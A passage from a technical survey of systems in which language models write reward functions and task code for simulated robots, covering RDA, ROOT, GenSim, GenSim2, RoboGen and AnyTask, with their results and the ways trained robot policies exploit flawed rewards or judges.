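2. It writes several reward functions. Each is a weighted sum of terms for the subtasks, scaled from 0 to 1, plus a large bonus for success.
3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each reward.
4. GPT-5 reviews three recorded attempts by each policy. It gets video frames and the values of the reward terms, gives each subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains the score.
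5. RDA combines the explanations into a summary of recurring failures and selects the reward with the highest average score.
6. GPT-5 rewrites at most one subtask, then revises the selected reward to fix the failures.

The search runs for five rounds. Apart from the subtasks, RDA differs from Eureka mainly in steps 4 and 5. Eureka selects rewards by the task metric, whereas RDA selects them by GPT-5's scores, so the reward it selects in a round may not be the one that leads to the most successes.

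A simpler option is to use the visual judge only as a filter. Lee and colleagues cite an automated reward search for the racing game Gran Turismo, in which a vision-language model screens out unsafe candidates. They object that such a filter detects bad behaviour but does not show how to change the reward.

### From pushing with the torso to pushing with both hands

GPT-5 divided the package task into seven subtasks, including placing both hands on the back of the box and pushing it forward. One early policy pushed the box by leaning its torso against it. GPT-5 scored the hand subtask 0.5, citing weak values of the hand-contact term, and concluded that the reward for forward motion had outweighed the reward for hand contact. It then rewrote the subtask to require continuous contact with both hands.

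The revised code gives each hand a contact score, c₁ and c₂, and makes the forward reward depend on the lower one:

r = (1 − exp(−v)) · min(c₁, c₂)

Here v is the forward speed of the box in metres per second. At 0.4 m/s, r is 0.30 if both hands score 0.9, but only 0.03 if one scores 0.1. If the formula used the average of the two scores instead of the minimum, r would be 0.16 in the second case. GPT-5 applied the same factor to the reward for bringing the box closer to the target. It did not mention such a condition on the success bonus in its notes, so a throw that passes the success test could still earn the bonus.

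The contact score also depends mainly on the distance between the hand and the centre of the box's back face, not on whether the hand touches the box. Two palms pressed on the face 20 cm to either side of the centre score about 0.36 each, while two hands hovering at the centre score almost 1.

Even so, the search improved the behaviour. A separate vision-language model scored alignment, meaning how well the behaviour followed the instruction. RDA reached a 100% success rate early on, when its alignment score was only 0.30, and later rounds raised that score to 0.68. Eureka's policy scored 0.28 for alignment.

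Describing a failure correctly is easier than finding its cause. In the published example, the box stops near the target and the humanoid stays pressed against it for almost 200 steps without registering a success. GPT-5 attributed this to imprecise placement, but the policy may instead have stopped short because doing so earned more reward. In the first reward published for this task, success earns 8 once and ends the attempt, while the other terms can add as much as 1.10 at every step. With the discount factor of 0.98 that Lee and colleagues used, a policy that earns more than about 0.16 per step beside the target does better by waiting there indefinitely than by finishing. This explanation is uncertain because the policy in the example learned from a reward with somewhat different terms, but the incentive is the same as for hovering near a drawer handle.

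GPT-5 did identify that kind of incentive in another task, in which an arm had to plug a charger into a socket. The arm held the plug just in front of the socket, and GPT-5 noted that the reward levelled off there. One of GPT-5's revised rewards has a term that rises steeply over the last centimetre.

### How much the video helps

Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four whole-body humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. They compared it with Eureka, using the same language model, instructions and computing budget for both.

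| Tasks | Reward | Alignment | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill | RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| ManiSkill | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| ManiSkill | Human-written, dense | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| HumanoidBench | RDA | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| HumanoidBench | Eureka | 0.47 | Slightly above RDA |
| HumanoidBench | Human-written, dense | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The two searches did almost equally well on the tabletop tasks, although only RDA solved the charger task. Lee and colleagues infer that numerical feedback is enough for short tasks. There may also be fewer wrong ways to place a cube than to move a package across a room. The video made a large difference to alignment on the humanoid tasks, but none to success. The comparison with the human-written rewards is less fair because HumanoidBench has no written instructions. Lee and colleagues wrote their own, so the benchmark's designers could not have written rewards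 to match them.

Lee and colleagues added the parts of RDA to Eureka one at a time to find out which part matters, and they averaged the results over the charger and package tasks.

| Version | Alignment | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Also continues training from the best earlier policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Also analyses video | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Also uses subtasks (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

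Video analysis accounts for nearly all of the gain in alignment. But Eureka had particular trouble with both tasks, so the gain would probably be smaller on others. Adding video may have changed both how the search selects rewards and the information GPT-5 receives about them, and the test doesn't separate the two effects.

Even with good feedback, the system still needed to try several rewards per round. With one candidate instead of eight, the full system's success rate on the two tasks fell from 1.00 to 0.20. A complete search takes 20 to 40 GPU-hours for a ManiSkill task and 240 to 360 for a humanoid task. RDA also had trouble when subtasks conflicted. In a basketball task, the rewards for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw it.

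### Do people agree with the visual judge?

The alignment scores come from GPT-4.1, which rated videos from 1 to 5. To reduce bias, Lee and colleagues chose a different model from the one that guides the search, but both come from OpenAI and may make similar errors. They report no human ratings of alignment, so their results show that a second model rated RDA's behaviour higher, but not whether people would.

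The scale is also unclear, because Lee and colleagues say they divided each rating by 5, which makes 0.2 the lowest possible score, yet they report 0.08 for the human-written reward on the package task. Each task has 60 ratings per method, but these cover only three trained policies, so each method's HumanoidBench average depends on 12 policies.

People can also judge the results during the search, as they do in Eureka by commenting on a robot's gait. Ma and colleagues report that the rewards matched human intentions better as the comments accumulated, without any retraining of GPT-4. REvolve's original version uses human ratings, which are easier to give than comments but carry less information about what to change. The amount of video to watch can be manageable. For example, an RDA search on a humanoid task trains 40 policies and reviews three attempts by each, for a total of 120 short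 videos.

In *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026), people checked the finished policies, and the results allow a rough comparison between human and machine judges. ROOT searches for rewards that produce a particular style of movement, such as a trot or a crab-like sideways walk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the rewards, and Gemini 3.1 Pro describes videos of the trained robot. ROOT stores every trial, including failures, in a tree with its code, measurements and video description. Before the next trial, Claude proposes which earlier reward to revise and how, criticizes the proposal under a second prompt, and settles on a plan under a third.

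On seven tasks with simulated legged robots, a panel of three other vision-language models gave ROOT an average of 4.14 out of 5. The best of five competitors, Language to Rewards, averaged 3.56. But the panel's scores for the trot don't match the simulator's measurements well. The table includes LAPP, a method that learns a reward from a language model's preferences between attempts.

| Method | Panel's score for the trot | Measured accuracy |
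|---|---|---|
| ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% |
| Eureka | 4.67 | 79.6% |
| CARD | 4.67 | 79.5% |
| Language to Rewards | 4.61 | 9.8% |
| Text2Reward | 4.50 | 78.1% |
| LAPP | 3.94 | 0.0% |

Measured accuracy is the product of four scores, for survival, speed, foot contacts and smoothness, so one low score can bring it close to zero. The panel's task description did not mention the target speed of 0.5 m/s, which may explain part of the mismatch. Sadikoglu and colleagues still conclude that a panel's ratings cannot establish that the legs move in the right pattern.

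Sadikoglu and colleagues also showed people pairs of videos for three of the tasks, one of ROOT's policy and one of a competitor's. Leaving out ties, people preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of the pairs, depending on the task. The panel had rated ROOT 0.7 to 1.5 points above the average competitor on the same tasks. People and models therefore both favoured ROOT, but the human preference was weak, and 51% is close to chance. The researchers do not say how many people took part, so the margin of error is unknown. If human and machine judges differ in the same way on RDA's humanoid tasks, people would see a smaller lead for RDA over Eureka than 0.70 against 0.47.

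ROOT's own tests give less information about the value of video. Removing the record of earlier trials reduced the panel's average score on three tasks from 3.98 to 2.80, and removing the video descriptions as well reduced it to 1.84. Sadikoglu and colleagues did not test removing only the video descriptions.

### When the judge's verdict becomes the reward

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) tested using a vision-language model's verdict directly as the reward, which avoids the need for reward code. Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available model, viewed each attempt and returned 1 for success or 0 for failure. On a task in which an arm had to fit a nut onto a peg, the policy learned to collect high rewards from the model without ever completing the task.

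The cause was false positives. In a similar task, the arm had to pick up a can and put it in a bin. Gumbsch and colleagues cut successful demonstrations short at different points and asked the model whether each clip showed the task completed. It recognized every completed placement, but it also passed 26.1% of the unfinished clips, often when the arm had only picked up the can. Such errors can become more common during training, because the robot learns to repeat whatever the judge rewards, as with the wrong drawer in Luo and colleagues' experiment. Here, it could learn to lift the can and stop.

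Gumbsch and colleagues reduced the problem by having a second model rewrite the instruction. It proposed 100 revisions per run and kept those that led to better verdicts on three demonstrations, penalizing false positives far more than missed successes. For the can, false positives fell to zero, but the share of true successes that the judging model recognized also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. Those figures come from the same demonstrations that guided the rewriting, so they probably overstate the method's benefit. But policies trained with the new instructions also improved, with success rates rising by up to 40 percentage points. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the gain was about 20 points after 100 attempts.

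The judge in RDA also makes mistakes, but RDA's policies have less opportunity to exploit them. The policies train on reward code that reads the simulator's state, and the judge evaluates them only after training, so its errors affect which reward the search selects. Choosing the best of eight candidates can make a behaviour at most eight times as likely as it was among the candidates. If one reward in a thousand produces a policy that the judge overrates, the chance of selecting such a policy in that round is at most 0.8%. Reinforcement learning has no comparable limit and can turn something a robot does once in a thousand attempts into something it does every time.

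This protection weakens over several rounds. Each new round revises the selected reward, and RDA can continue training the selected policy, so behaviour that the judge wrongly favoured once may carry over. The judge, GPT-5, also receives the values of the reward terms. If a term named "hand contact" measures distance instead, its high values could lead GPT-5 to misinterpret the video.

Speed is another reason to judge only finished policies. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that a model the same size as the one Gumbsch and colleagues used took about 0.36 seconds per progress estimate. RDA trains each ManiSkill candidate for 50 million steps. Estimating progress at only every tenth step would still take 500 hours per candidate if the model handled one query at a time.

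A competent policy can be trained briefly on rewards from an imperfect visual judge without collapsing. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their model to estimate how far a task had progressed, and used its estimate, updated every ten steps, to further train a policy that already succeeded in 55.6% of ManiSkill attempts. After about 77,000 queries to the judge, the policy succeeded in 58.9% of attempts, compared with 60.7% when the reward came from the simulator. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because the gain is about as large as the variation between evaluation runs and they trained only one policy per reward.

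Using the judge less often also cannot make up for poor rankings. In a test on real robots, Wu and colleagues recorded 60 attempts at each of four tasks, had a model score them, and trained the policy to imitate the high-scoring ones. Success at opening a drawer rose from 47% to 62% with the fine-tuned model as judge, but fell to 18% with the original model, even though that model saw only finished attempts.

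## Writing task code for tabletop manipulation

Every reward search described so far starts from a task that people have already programmed. In a task with a drawer, for example, the drawer is already in the scene, the simulator provides its position, and there is a test for success. Training a robot on a hundred tasks requires a hundred such programs. *GenSim* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write them, starting with 10 tasks written by people and ending with more than 100.

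GenSim builds on Ravens, a benchmark in which a simulated arm with a suction gripper rearranges objects on a table. Every action consists of two gripper poses (positions with orientations), usually one for picking an object up and one for putting it down, but they can also be the start and end of a push.

### What a task class contains

In GenSim, a task is a Python class that can set up any number of scenes. Its reset function places the objects anew and lists the goals each time it runs. The table shows the parts of color-ordered insertion, one of the tasks GPT-4 wrote.

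| Part of the class | In color-ordered insertion |
|---|---|
| Step limit | 20 actions |
| Assets | Four L-shaped blocks and four fixtures with L-shaped holes, one of each in red, blue, green and yellow |
| Start poses | A random pose on the table for every object |
| Spatial goals | Four goals, each sending one block to the fixture of the same colour |
| Language goals | One instruction per spatial goal, such as to put the red block in the L-shaped hole |
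| Reward | A quarter of the total for each goal |

A spatial goal consists of objects, target poses, and a grid of ones and zeros that determines which object may go to which target. With two identical blocks and two holes, a 2×2 grid of ones allows either block to go in either hole. Here each goal has one block and one target, so the grid is a single 1.

The task combines block insertion, a human-written task with the L-shaped block and its fixture, with another human-written task in which the robot puts blocks in bowls of a given colour. GPT-4 added the order, which depends only on the sequence in which the program lists the goals. It also wrote a ranking of the colours, but the rest of the code doesn't use it. The instruction doesn't specify which of the four holes the block belongs in, so a policy has to learn the colour matching from demonstrations.

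### From a description to working code

GenSim separates inventing a task from programming it:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task, with a name, a short description and a list of assets. The prompt contains the available assets, sample tasks, the names of earlier tasks, and some bad proposals with reasons for rejecting them.
2. GPT-4 picks four tasks from the library whose code could serve as a reference.
3. It writes the new class, with those four programs in the prompt.
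4. The system runs the code, and a scripted robot attempts the task.
5. GPT-4 reviews the task three times, and the task enters the library only if the reviews agree to accept it.

The first step uses a high randomness setting to encourage variety, and the next two use none. When the new task was to build an arch from coloured blocks, GPT-4 chose an earlier arch task, an insertion task and two stacking tasks as references.

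The reference code gives GPT-4 examples of conventions that it would otherwise have to guess. For example, Ravens represents a pose as a position and a rotation, but GPT-4 sometimes treated this pair as a list of three coordinates. It also used objects that don't exist, made blocks too large to stack, and gave the matching grid the wrong dimensions. Wang and colleagues collected such mistakes in an "error book" and included them in later prompts.

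The reviews in step 5 cover both the idea and the code. In one proposal, the robot had to move L-shaped blocks to new fixtures in a set colour order from left to right. One review rejected it as too similar to color-ordered insertion. Another described the idea as interesting but pointed out that the code placed the fixtures at random and ignored the left-to-right order. Requiring the three reviews to agree makes the filter stricter, but they come from the same model and may all miss the same flaws.

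The pipeline has two modes. In exploratory mode, GPT-4 chooses which tasks to add, and each accepted task becomes a possible reference for later ones. This can make common kinds of task even more common. Many of the generated tasks involve picking and placing objects to match colours, while few involve rope or piles of small objects. In goal-directed mode, a person names a target task, and GPT-4 either writes the code for that task or proposes simpler ones that should help a robot learn it.

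### Three nested pass rates

Wang and colleagues measure what percentage of all generated programs have correct syntax, what percentage also run in the simulator, and for what percentage the scripted robot also completes a demonstration. Running the programs exposes invented assets and many coding errors, and attempting the demonstration exposes goals that the robot cannot reach.

In exploratory mode, a two-step prompt with reference code and the task library had higher pass rates than either a single prompt for both the task description and code or a prompt with less reference code.

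They compared language models in goal-directed mode on ten task names that were not in the library. GPT-4 did best. Fine-tuning (further training) on 112 tasks from the library, each pairing a task name with its code, improved both GPT-3.5 and Code Llama, an open model from Meta.

Fine-tuning made the largest difference for Code Llama. Before fine-tuning, the model copied the example program in its prompt, or gave unusable answers if there was no example. Afterwards it wrote properly structured classes and performed about as well as GPT-3.5. The training took around four hours on two GPUs, and a fine-tuned model is cheaper to use because it needs only a short prompt.

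Wang and colleagues show these results as bar charts. Each model wrote three programs for each of the ten tasks, so a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of at least 9 percentage points. Small differences between models are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

Fine-tuned models could also write well-formed code for the wrong task. GPT-3, an older model that Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned, wrote a program that excluded red from the container colours but then required the robot to use the red container. In another test, the robot had to place a cylinder on a pallet and then a block on the cylinder. The fine-tuned Code Llama left out the pallet, and GPT-4, without fine-tuning, got the order wrong.

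### How much people had to check

GenSim generated 120 tasks with working demonstrations, although some are the same task under different names. To measure how much human effort it takes to filter the tasks, Wang and colleagues had three people with different levels of experience review 30 of them. The reviewers mostly watched a video and judged whether the robot's movements matched the instruction.

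| Reviewer | Average time per task | Tasks accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8 seconds | 80% |
| 2 | 5.1 seconds | 63% |
| 3 | 17.4 seconds | 41% |

Reviewers took about 12 seconds per task on average, so one person could review all 120 tasks in under half an hour. But they accepted only 61% on average, and the strictest accepted about half as many as the most lenient, so the number of usable tasks depends on who checks them. People also contributed the 10 starting tasks, the object models, the examples of bad proposals and the error book.

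### Why demonstrations are nearly free

A goal in Ravens contains almost all the information a scripted robot needs. The script finds an object that is not yet at its target, reads the object's current and target poses from the simulator, then picks it up and places it at the target pose. The same script works for every task of this form, so GPT-4 doesn't have to write any movements. It also needs no dense reward or trained policy to produce demonstrations, whereas Eureka may train up to 400 policies for a single task.

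The script also limits which tasks are possible. Opening a drawer isn't, because the robot has to hold the handle and pull in a fixed direction, and the goal is a joint position instead of a place on the table. GPT-4 still proposed tasks that the script doesn't support. In one, the robot had to lift a ball over a wall with a spatula. In another, it had to put blocks in bowls and then stack the bowls, but the code had no goal for the stacking.

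A completed demonstration is also limited evidence that the code matches the task description. The script and the reward use the same list of goals, so if GPT-4 writes the wrong goals, the robot carries them out and still receives the full reward. One published task is described as building a pyramid with red, blue, green and yellow blocks from bottom to top, but its code puts the red, blue and green blocks side by side.

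The script can also fail on a valid task. *FactorSim* (Sun, Harini and colleagues, 2024) retested GenSim's prompts on a benchmark of 50 GenSim tasks, counting a task as completed if the scripted robot collected 99% of the reward in half of its attempts. Completion rates were low for every method, partly because of the robot. For example, when it had to fill a container with balls, the balls often rolled out of its view.

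Sun and colleagues therefore also checked by hand whether the programs that ran matched their descriptions. Their method splits a description into steps and shows the language model only the parts of the program relevant to each step. It produced more programs that ran and more that matched their descriptions than GenSim's prompts did. The advantage was clearest for tasks with several spatial relations, such as "on top of" and "left of", because the model could handle them one at a time.

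### GenSim2 and objects with joints

Tasks involving drawers, laptops and safes require a more capable source of demonstrations. *GenSim2* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a planner that works with keypoints, which are marked positions on an object. Half of its 100 generated tasks involve a single movement, such as opening a box, and half involve several steps. Each jointed object has only one movable joint, so the language model can more easily identify the part that moves.

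GPT-4 again writes a description and then the task code. GPT-4V, a version that also takes images, then plans the movement from a picture of the scene and the object's keypoints. For a drawer, this could work as follows:

1. A person has marked a keypoint on the handle.
2. GPT-4V writes constraints, for instance that the gripper must meet this keypoint and face the drawer.
3. An optimizer computes a gripper pose that satisfies the constraints.
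4. GPT-4V adds movements before and after that pose, such as an approach and a straight pull backwards.

Because the constraints refer to keypoints instead of fixed coordinates, the same plan can work for drawers of different sizes in different positions. The planner takes about two seconds to turn the plan into a movement. When Hua's team prompted GPT-4 for the constraints and the movements in one response, the success rate was much lower. Removing the image also lowered the success rate, because GPT-4 had to estimate the positions of the object's parts without it.

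If the planner cannot express a task, for example because it involves a thin object or complicated contact, GenSim2 can use reinforcement learning. The language model then writes a reward function using example rewards and a list of ready-made terms. This extends the range of tasks, but getting demonstrations again requires training a policy.

GenSim2 creates tasks with several steps in two ways. In the top-down approach, the language model generates a long task and splits it into subtasks, each of which needs a new plan. In the bottom-up approach, the model combines subtasks from the existing library. Hua and colleagues compared both with RoboGen, a pipeline that writes a reward for each task and usually trains a policy on it.

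| System | Tasks | Ran without errors | Robot solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenSim2 | One movement | 94% | 78% |
| RoboGen | One movement | 94% | 58% |
| GenSim2, bottom-up | Several steps | 100% | 68% |
| GenSim2, top-down with GPT-4 | Several steps | 83% | 54% |
| GenSim2, top-down with o1 | Several steps | 87% | 60% |
| RoboGen | Several steps | 76% | 43% |

On single movements, code from both systems ran equally often, so the 20-point difference arose when the robot tried to solve the task. Hua and colleagues attribute the difference to the planner, since reinforcement learning on a generated reward fails more easily. The two systems also attempted different tasks, and RoboGen's may have been harder. The bottom-up approach probably did better than the top-down one because it reused subtasks that already worked. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before answering, split tasks into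 subtasks somewhat better than GPT-4.

GenSim2 automates some steps but still relies on people. A person must mark one to three keypoints on each object, which takes about eight seconds, and may also have to reject bad plans so that GPT-4V tries again. Hua and colleagues tried using GPT-4V for this check, but its responses were sometimes irrelevant. A person also demonstrated one of their two illustrated long tasks, preparing breakfast in seven steps, by remote control because it was so complex.

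The system still saved time. Three users, including one GenSim2 author, took just under four minutes on average to create a task and its plan, compared with 11 minutes by hand. They spent over 90% of the four minutes waiting for the language model, so a faster model would make the process much quicker.

### Task code since GenSim2

More recent systems check generated code in smaller pieces. *V-CAGE* (Liu, Wang and Ye, 2026) generates tasks from the objects in RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots. A language model splits an instruction such as "get ready for work" into subtasks and writes code for each by filling in a skill template, for example one for picking up an object and placing it in a container. The system runs each subtask several times and keeps it only if more than half of the attempts succeed.

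This threshold still allows unreliable subtasks. If a task has four steps and each succeeds 60% of the time, only 13% of complete attempts succeed, so the system needs about eight attempts per demonstration. This is practical because simulated attempts take little time and compute. After each step, Gemini 3, a vision-language model from Google, checks an image of the result, and the system abandons the attempt if the step has visibly failed. In GenSim, GPT-4 reviews the code but not the robot's movements.

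*Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu et al., 2026) surveys other recent task generators, including RoboLab, which sends syntax errors and missing assets back to the language model for repair. Such feedback should raise the first two of GenSim's pass rates. No one seems to have published a re-run of all three tests with a language model from 2026, so it is unclear how far the rates have risen. The closest recent evidence covers only one part of a task, the success test, and the versions GPT-5.6 Sol wrote mostly agreed with the official ones.

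Newer figures cover programs that control a robot in an existing task. Elmaaroufi and colleagues used coding agents that can run their code in the simulator, read the errors and edit several files before they submit a program. The programs succeeded in 70.0% of 700 attempts on Robosuite, a manipulation benchmark, and in 45.0% of 3,000 attempts on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the positions of objects or the instructions. An earlier agent had reached 68.3% on Robosuite when it could correct its code during an attempt, and 24% when it could not.

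These programs could provide demonstrations for generated tasks that neither a pick-and-place script nor a keypoint planner can handle. However, their success rates are 45% to 70%, so when a demonstration failed, it would often be unclear whether the task or the control program was at fault.

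## Pipelines that propose the task, build the scene and choose how to learn

GenSim starts with ten working tasks and a fixed set of tabletop objects, so GPT-4 always has a similar program to imitate. Without a task library, the language model has to choose which tasks are worth learning, the objects in the scene and their sizes, and a method that could teach the robot each part of the task. These choices also have to be consistent. For example, a reward for opening a door is useless if the door is already open at the start.

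*RoboGen* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline in which GPT-4 makes nearly all of these decisions. The pipeline generates manipulation tasks for a robot arm, movements for legged robots, and tasks with soft materials such as dough. One generated task is to put a bowl of soup in a microwave and set the timer.

### From a microwave to a task

RoboGen first picks a robot and an object, for example an arm and a microwave. The microwave comes from PartNet-Mobility, a database of objects with movable joints and labelled parts. GPT-4 receives a list of the joints and the labels, which identify one joint as the door's hinge and another as the timer knob. The prompt contains instructions to propose household tasks, other than cleaning the object or taking it apart, and one worked example about an oven.

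GPT-4 returns several tasks, each with a name, a description, any extra objects it needs, and the relevant joints. In the published example, it proposes heating a bowl of soup, which needs the bowl of soup as an extra object and uses the joints of the door and the timer knob. RoboGen samples a different object each time, which leads GPT-4 to propose different tasks. For legged robots and soft materials, RoboGen gives GPT-4 a few example tasks instead of an object.

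### Building the scene

The scene takes four steps:

1. GPT-4 lists the objects the task needs, plus others that would plausibly be nearby. RoboGen searches Objaverse, a collection of more than 800,000 3D models, for the ten closest matches to each. A vision-language model captions a picture of each match, and GPT-4 uses the caption to reject unsuitable ones.
2. GPT-4 sets realistic sizes and makes sure that the bowl fits inside the microwave.
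3. It sets the starting position of each joint, so that a door the robot must open starts shut.
4. It chooses a position for each object. If two objects overlap, a program pushes them apart.

The second step is needed because 3D models often come in arbitrary sizes. When Wang and colleagues skipped it on seven example tasks, pictures of the objects matched their descriptions much less closely.

### Choosing a method for each subtask

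GPT-4 then splits the task into subtasks and chooses one of three methods for each, guided by examples in the prompt.

- Motion planning computes a path that avoids collisions. It suits approaching, grasping and releasing objects.
- Reinforcement learning suits continuous contact, such as turning a knob. GPT-4 writes the reward function, with three example rewards in the prompt.
- Trajectory optimization suits soft materials. It starts with a sequence of actions and improves it in small steps, using the simulator to calculate how each action affects the result. The goal is always to bring the material closer to a target shape.

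The soup task has seven subtasks, four with motion planning and three with reinforcement learning. This sequence would fit those numbers:

| Subtask | Method | What GPT-4 has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the door | Motion planning | The part to grasp |
| Open the door | Reinforcement learning | A reward based on the door's angle |
| Grasp the bowl | Motion planning | The object to grasp |
| Move the bowl inside | Reinforcement learning | A reward based on the bowl's position |
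| Release the bowl | Motion planning | The object to release |
| Grasp the timer knob | Motion planning | The part to grasp |
| Turn the knob | Reinforcement learning | A reward based on the knob's angle |

The arm has a suction cup, which makes grasping easier. To grasp the door, a program picks a random point on its surface, plans a path to a position 3 cm in front of that point, and moves the cup straight in until it touches. The choice of point can matter a lot, because a door takes much more force to open from near the hinge than from the opposite edge.

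RoboGen trains the subtasks in order. It runs the learning method eight times on each, then starts the next subtask from the end state with the highest reward. A reinforcement learning subtask takes two to three hours, so the soup task would need about six to nine hours. The average task takes four to five hours.

RoboGen selects runs by reward alone, so a mistaken reward affects every later step. If GPT-4 confuses the door's open and closed angles, RoboGen will pick the run that kept the door most firmly shut, and the arm will then have to try to put the bowl in the microwave with the door closed.

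### What the robots learned

Wang and colleagues measured skill learning on 69 generated tasks. A person watched the videos to judge success, and on average 77.4% of runs succeeded. The average was 74.5% for 50 tasks with jointed objects, 83% for 12 movements of legged robots, and nearly 90% for seven tasks with soft materials. Of the 50 jointed-object tasks, 19 succeeded in every run and one, opening a dispenser's lid, never did. Opening a drawer succeeded in 75% of runs and opening a microwave door in 25%. Most of these rates probably come from only a few runs per task.

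The 50 tasks are short, with at most four subtasks each. For longer tasks such as the soup, Wang and colleagues show four successful examples but give no success rates. The results also depend on what the simulator allows. One simulated four-legged robot had to jump higher than five metres and succeeded in every run, although no real one can jump nearly that high.

The skills RoboGen learns are also often closer to demonstrations than to policies, because motion planning and trajectory optimization produce one sequence of actions for one scene. The search method that RoboGen uses for legged robots, which Wang and colleagues found more stable than reinforcement learning, does the same.

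To test the choice of methods, they trained policies for 12 randomly selected tasks with reinforcement learning alone. Most of these tasks failed completely. Without motion planning, the arm has to find and grasp the right part by trial and error.

This shows that motion planning helps, but not that GPT-4 needs to choose between the methods. More than half of the 155 manipulation tasks that Wang and colleagues list have exactly two subtasks, one for motion planning and one for reinforcement learning. A fixed rule of planning the approach and then learning the movement would probably match GPT-4's choices in most of these tasks. Wang and colleagues did not compare GPT-4's choices with such a rule.

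### Gen2Sim, a parallel attempt

*Gen2Sim* (Katara, Xian and Fragkiadaki, 2023) presented a similar pipeline a month before RoboGen. Xian and Fragkiadaki also worked on RoboGen, and both systems follow a plan that Xian and others set out in an earlier position paper.

Gen2Sim differs mainly in where its objects come from and how its robot learns. It turns a single picture, such as a photo of an avocado, into a 3D model, and GPT-4 estimates the object's size and weight. Katara and colleagues call these estimates reasonable, and most are, but GPT-4 estimated an ear of corn to be 8 to 12 cm thick and to weigh only 50 to 100 grams. Objects with joints still come from existing databases.

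GPT-4 proposes tasks, splits them into subtasks, and writes a reward and a success test for each subtask. The prompt includes an example for opening a microwave door, with the reward q − d, where q is the door's position and d is the distance from the gripper to the handle. The robot learns every subtask by reinforcement learning, starting each one from states close to those where the previous one ended.

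Katara and colleagues say that the trained policies solve their tasks, and that training without subtasks fails on long tasks. They support this with videos but report no success rates, so Gen2Sim is evidence that such a pipeline can run, but provides little evidence of how often it works.

### AnyTask: trying several ways to get demonstrations

*ANYTASK* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent pipeline from the Robotics and AI Institute in Boston. A person chooses a task type, such as pick-and-place, and describes the robot and its workspace. The system then generates specific tasks of that type, so people do slightly more at this stage than they do with RoboGen.

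The objects come from a searchable database, for which GPT-4o records the colours, materials and shapes of each object and its parts, viewed from several angles. For a general task type, the system picks objects first and the language model then generates a task that uses them. For drawer opening, the model first specifies the kind of object required and the system then searches for a match. One of the resulting tasks is to pick up a large clamp and place it slightly in front of a cup.

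The language model then writes five functions, starting with the success test. It sees that test when it writes the other four, which should keep them consistent:

- the success test
- a reset function, which places the objects
- a function that selects what a learning algorithm can observe
- a first version of the reward
- a scripted policy, which attempts the task

Gong and colleagues checked how often the success test, reset function and observation function ran without errors. The rate was 64% with OpenAI's o1-mini, 76% with DeepSeek-R1 and 84% with o3-mini. Most errors were in the reset function, which must determine where objects can go. After they added advice about these errors to the prompt, the rate with o3-mini rose to 96%. That figure may be inflated, because the advice addressed mistakes from the same tests.

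RoboGen relies on GPT-4 to choose the right method in advance. AnyTask has three ways to produce demonstrations, so one can succeed where another fails:

- ViPR has a language model write a program from ready-made movements such as "grasp" and "move to". A vision-language model watches several attempts and revises the program.
- ViPR-Eureka searches for rewards as Eureka does, but starts many attempts with the gripper already in a promising position on the object.
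- ViPR-RL uses motion planning to reach the object and then a skill trained by reinforcement learning, with the success test as its reward.

The table shows the share of tasks that each method solved in simulation, from a set of more than 400.

| Task type | ViPR | ViPR-RL | ViPR-Eureka | At least one method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | 81% | 35% | 69% | 90% |
| Pick-and-place | 76% | 33% | 73% | 87% |
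| Pushing | 54% | – | 60% | 70% |
| Stacking | 44% | 9% | 33% | 54% |
| Drawer opening | 0% | 33% | 17% | 33% |

For every task type except drawer opening, combining the methods raised the share of tasks solved by about ten percentage points over the best single method. Each method has its own strengths. ViPR-Eureka learned to grasp a bleach bottle that can be grasped from only one angle, and ViPR-RL learned to knock an object over before stacking another on top. ViPR did best on tasks with several ordinary steps.

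AnyTask counts a task as solved if more than 10% of attempts succeed. This threshold is low for a robot but sensible for collecting data, because AnyTask keeps only the successful attempts. At a 10% success rate, it needs about ten attempts per demonstration. It runs the attempts without producing images, then replays the successes to record them. In one session, it recorded 500 demonstrations in about 36 minutes on a single graphics card.

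Demonstrations that pass the test can still be poor training data. Gong and colleagues trained policies to imitate such demonstrations on tasks for which all the methods had produced data. In simulation, policies trained on ViPR's demonstrations succeeded in 42.0% of lifting attempts, compared with 4.7% for ViPR-Eureka's. Success with ViPR's demonstrations was 40.7% for pick-and-place, 29.3% for pushing and only 2.0% for stacking. On drawer tasks, policies succeeded 29.1% of the time with ViPR-RL's demonstrations and 2.6% with ViPR-Eureka's. Selected policies later averaged 44% success on a real arm, although ViPR was given a ready-made drawer-opening skill for those tests.

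In pick-and-place tasks, ViPR-Eureka learned to push objects to their targets instead of picking them up, which Gong and colleagues describe as hacking the reward. The success test, written by a language model, compares only the start and end of an attempt, so it would accept a clamp that the robot had pushed into place. The stored demonstrations suggest that the pushes passed this test, which would mean that the robot policy exploited it.

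### How errors accumulate

Suppose a pipeline has five stages: proposing the task, building the scene, splitting the task into subtasks, writing the rewards and training. If each stage is right 90% of the time, errors are independent and no later stage corrects them, then about 59% of tasks (0.9⁵) are right at every stage. To raise that to 90%, each stage would have to be right about 98% of the time.

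Wang and colleagues inspected RoboGen's 155 manipulation tasks and found faults in 19, so 88% passed. This suggests that each of the first four stages was right about 97% of the time on average. Training was less reliable, with a success rate of 74.5%. If that rate holds for all sound tasks, about 65% of runs on newly proposed tasks would succeed.

| Source of the fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
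| An object cannot do what the task needs | 9 | The printer has no movable tray |
| The model confuses the positions of a joint | 2 | The window that the robot should open is already open |
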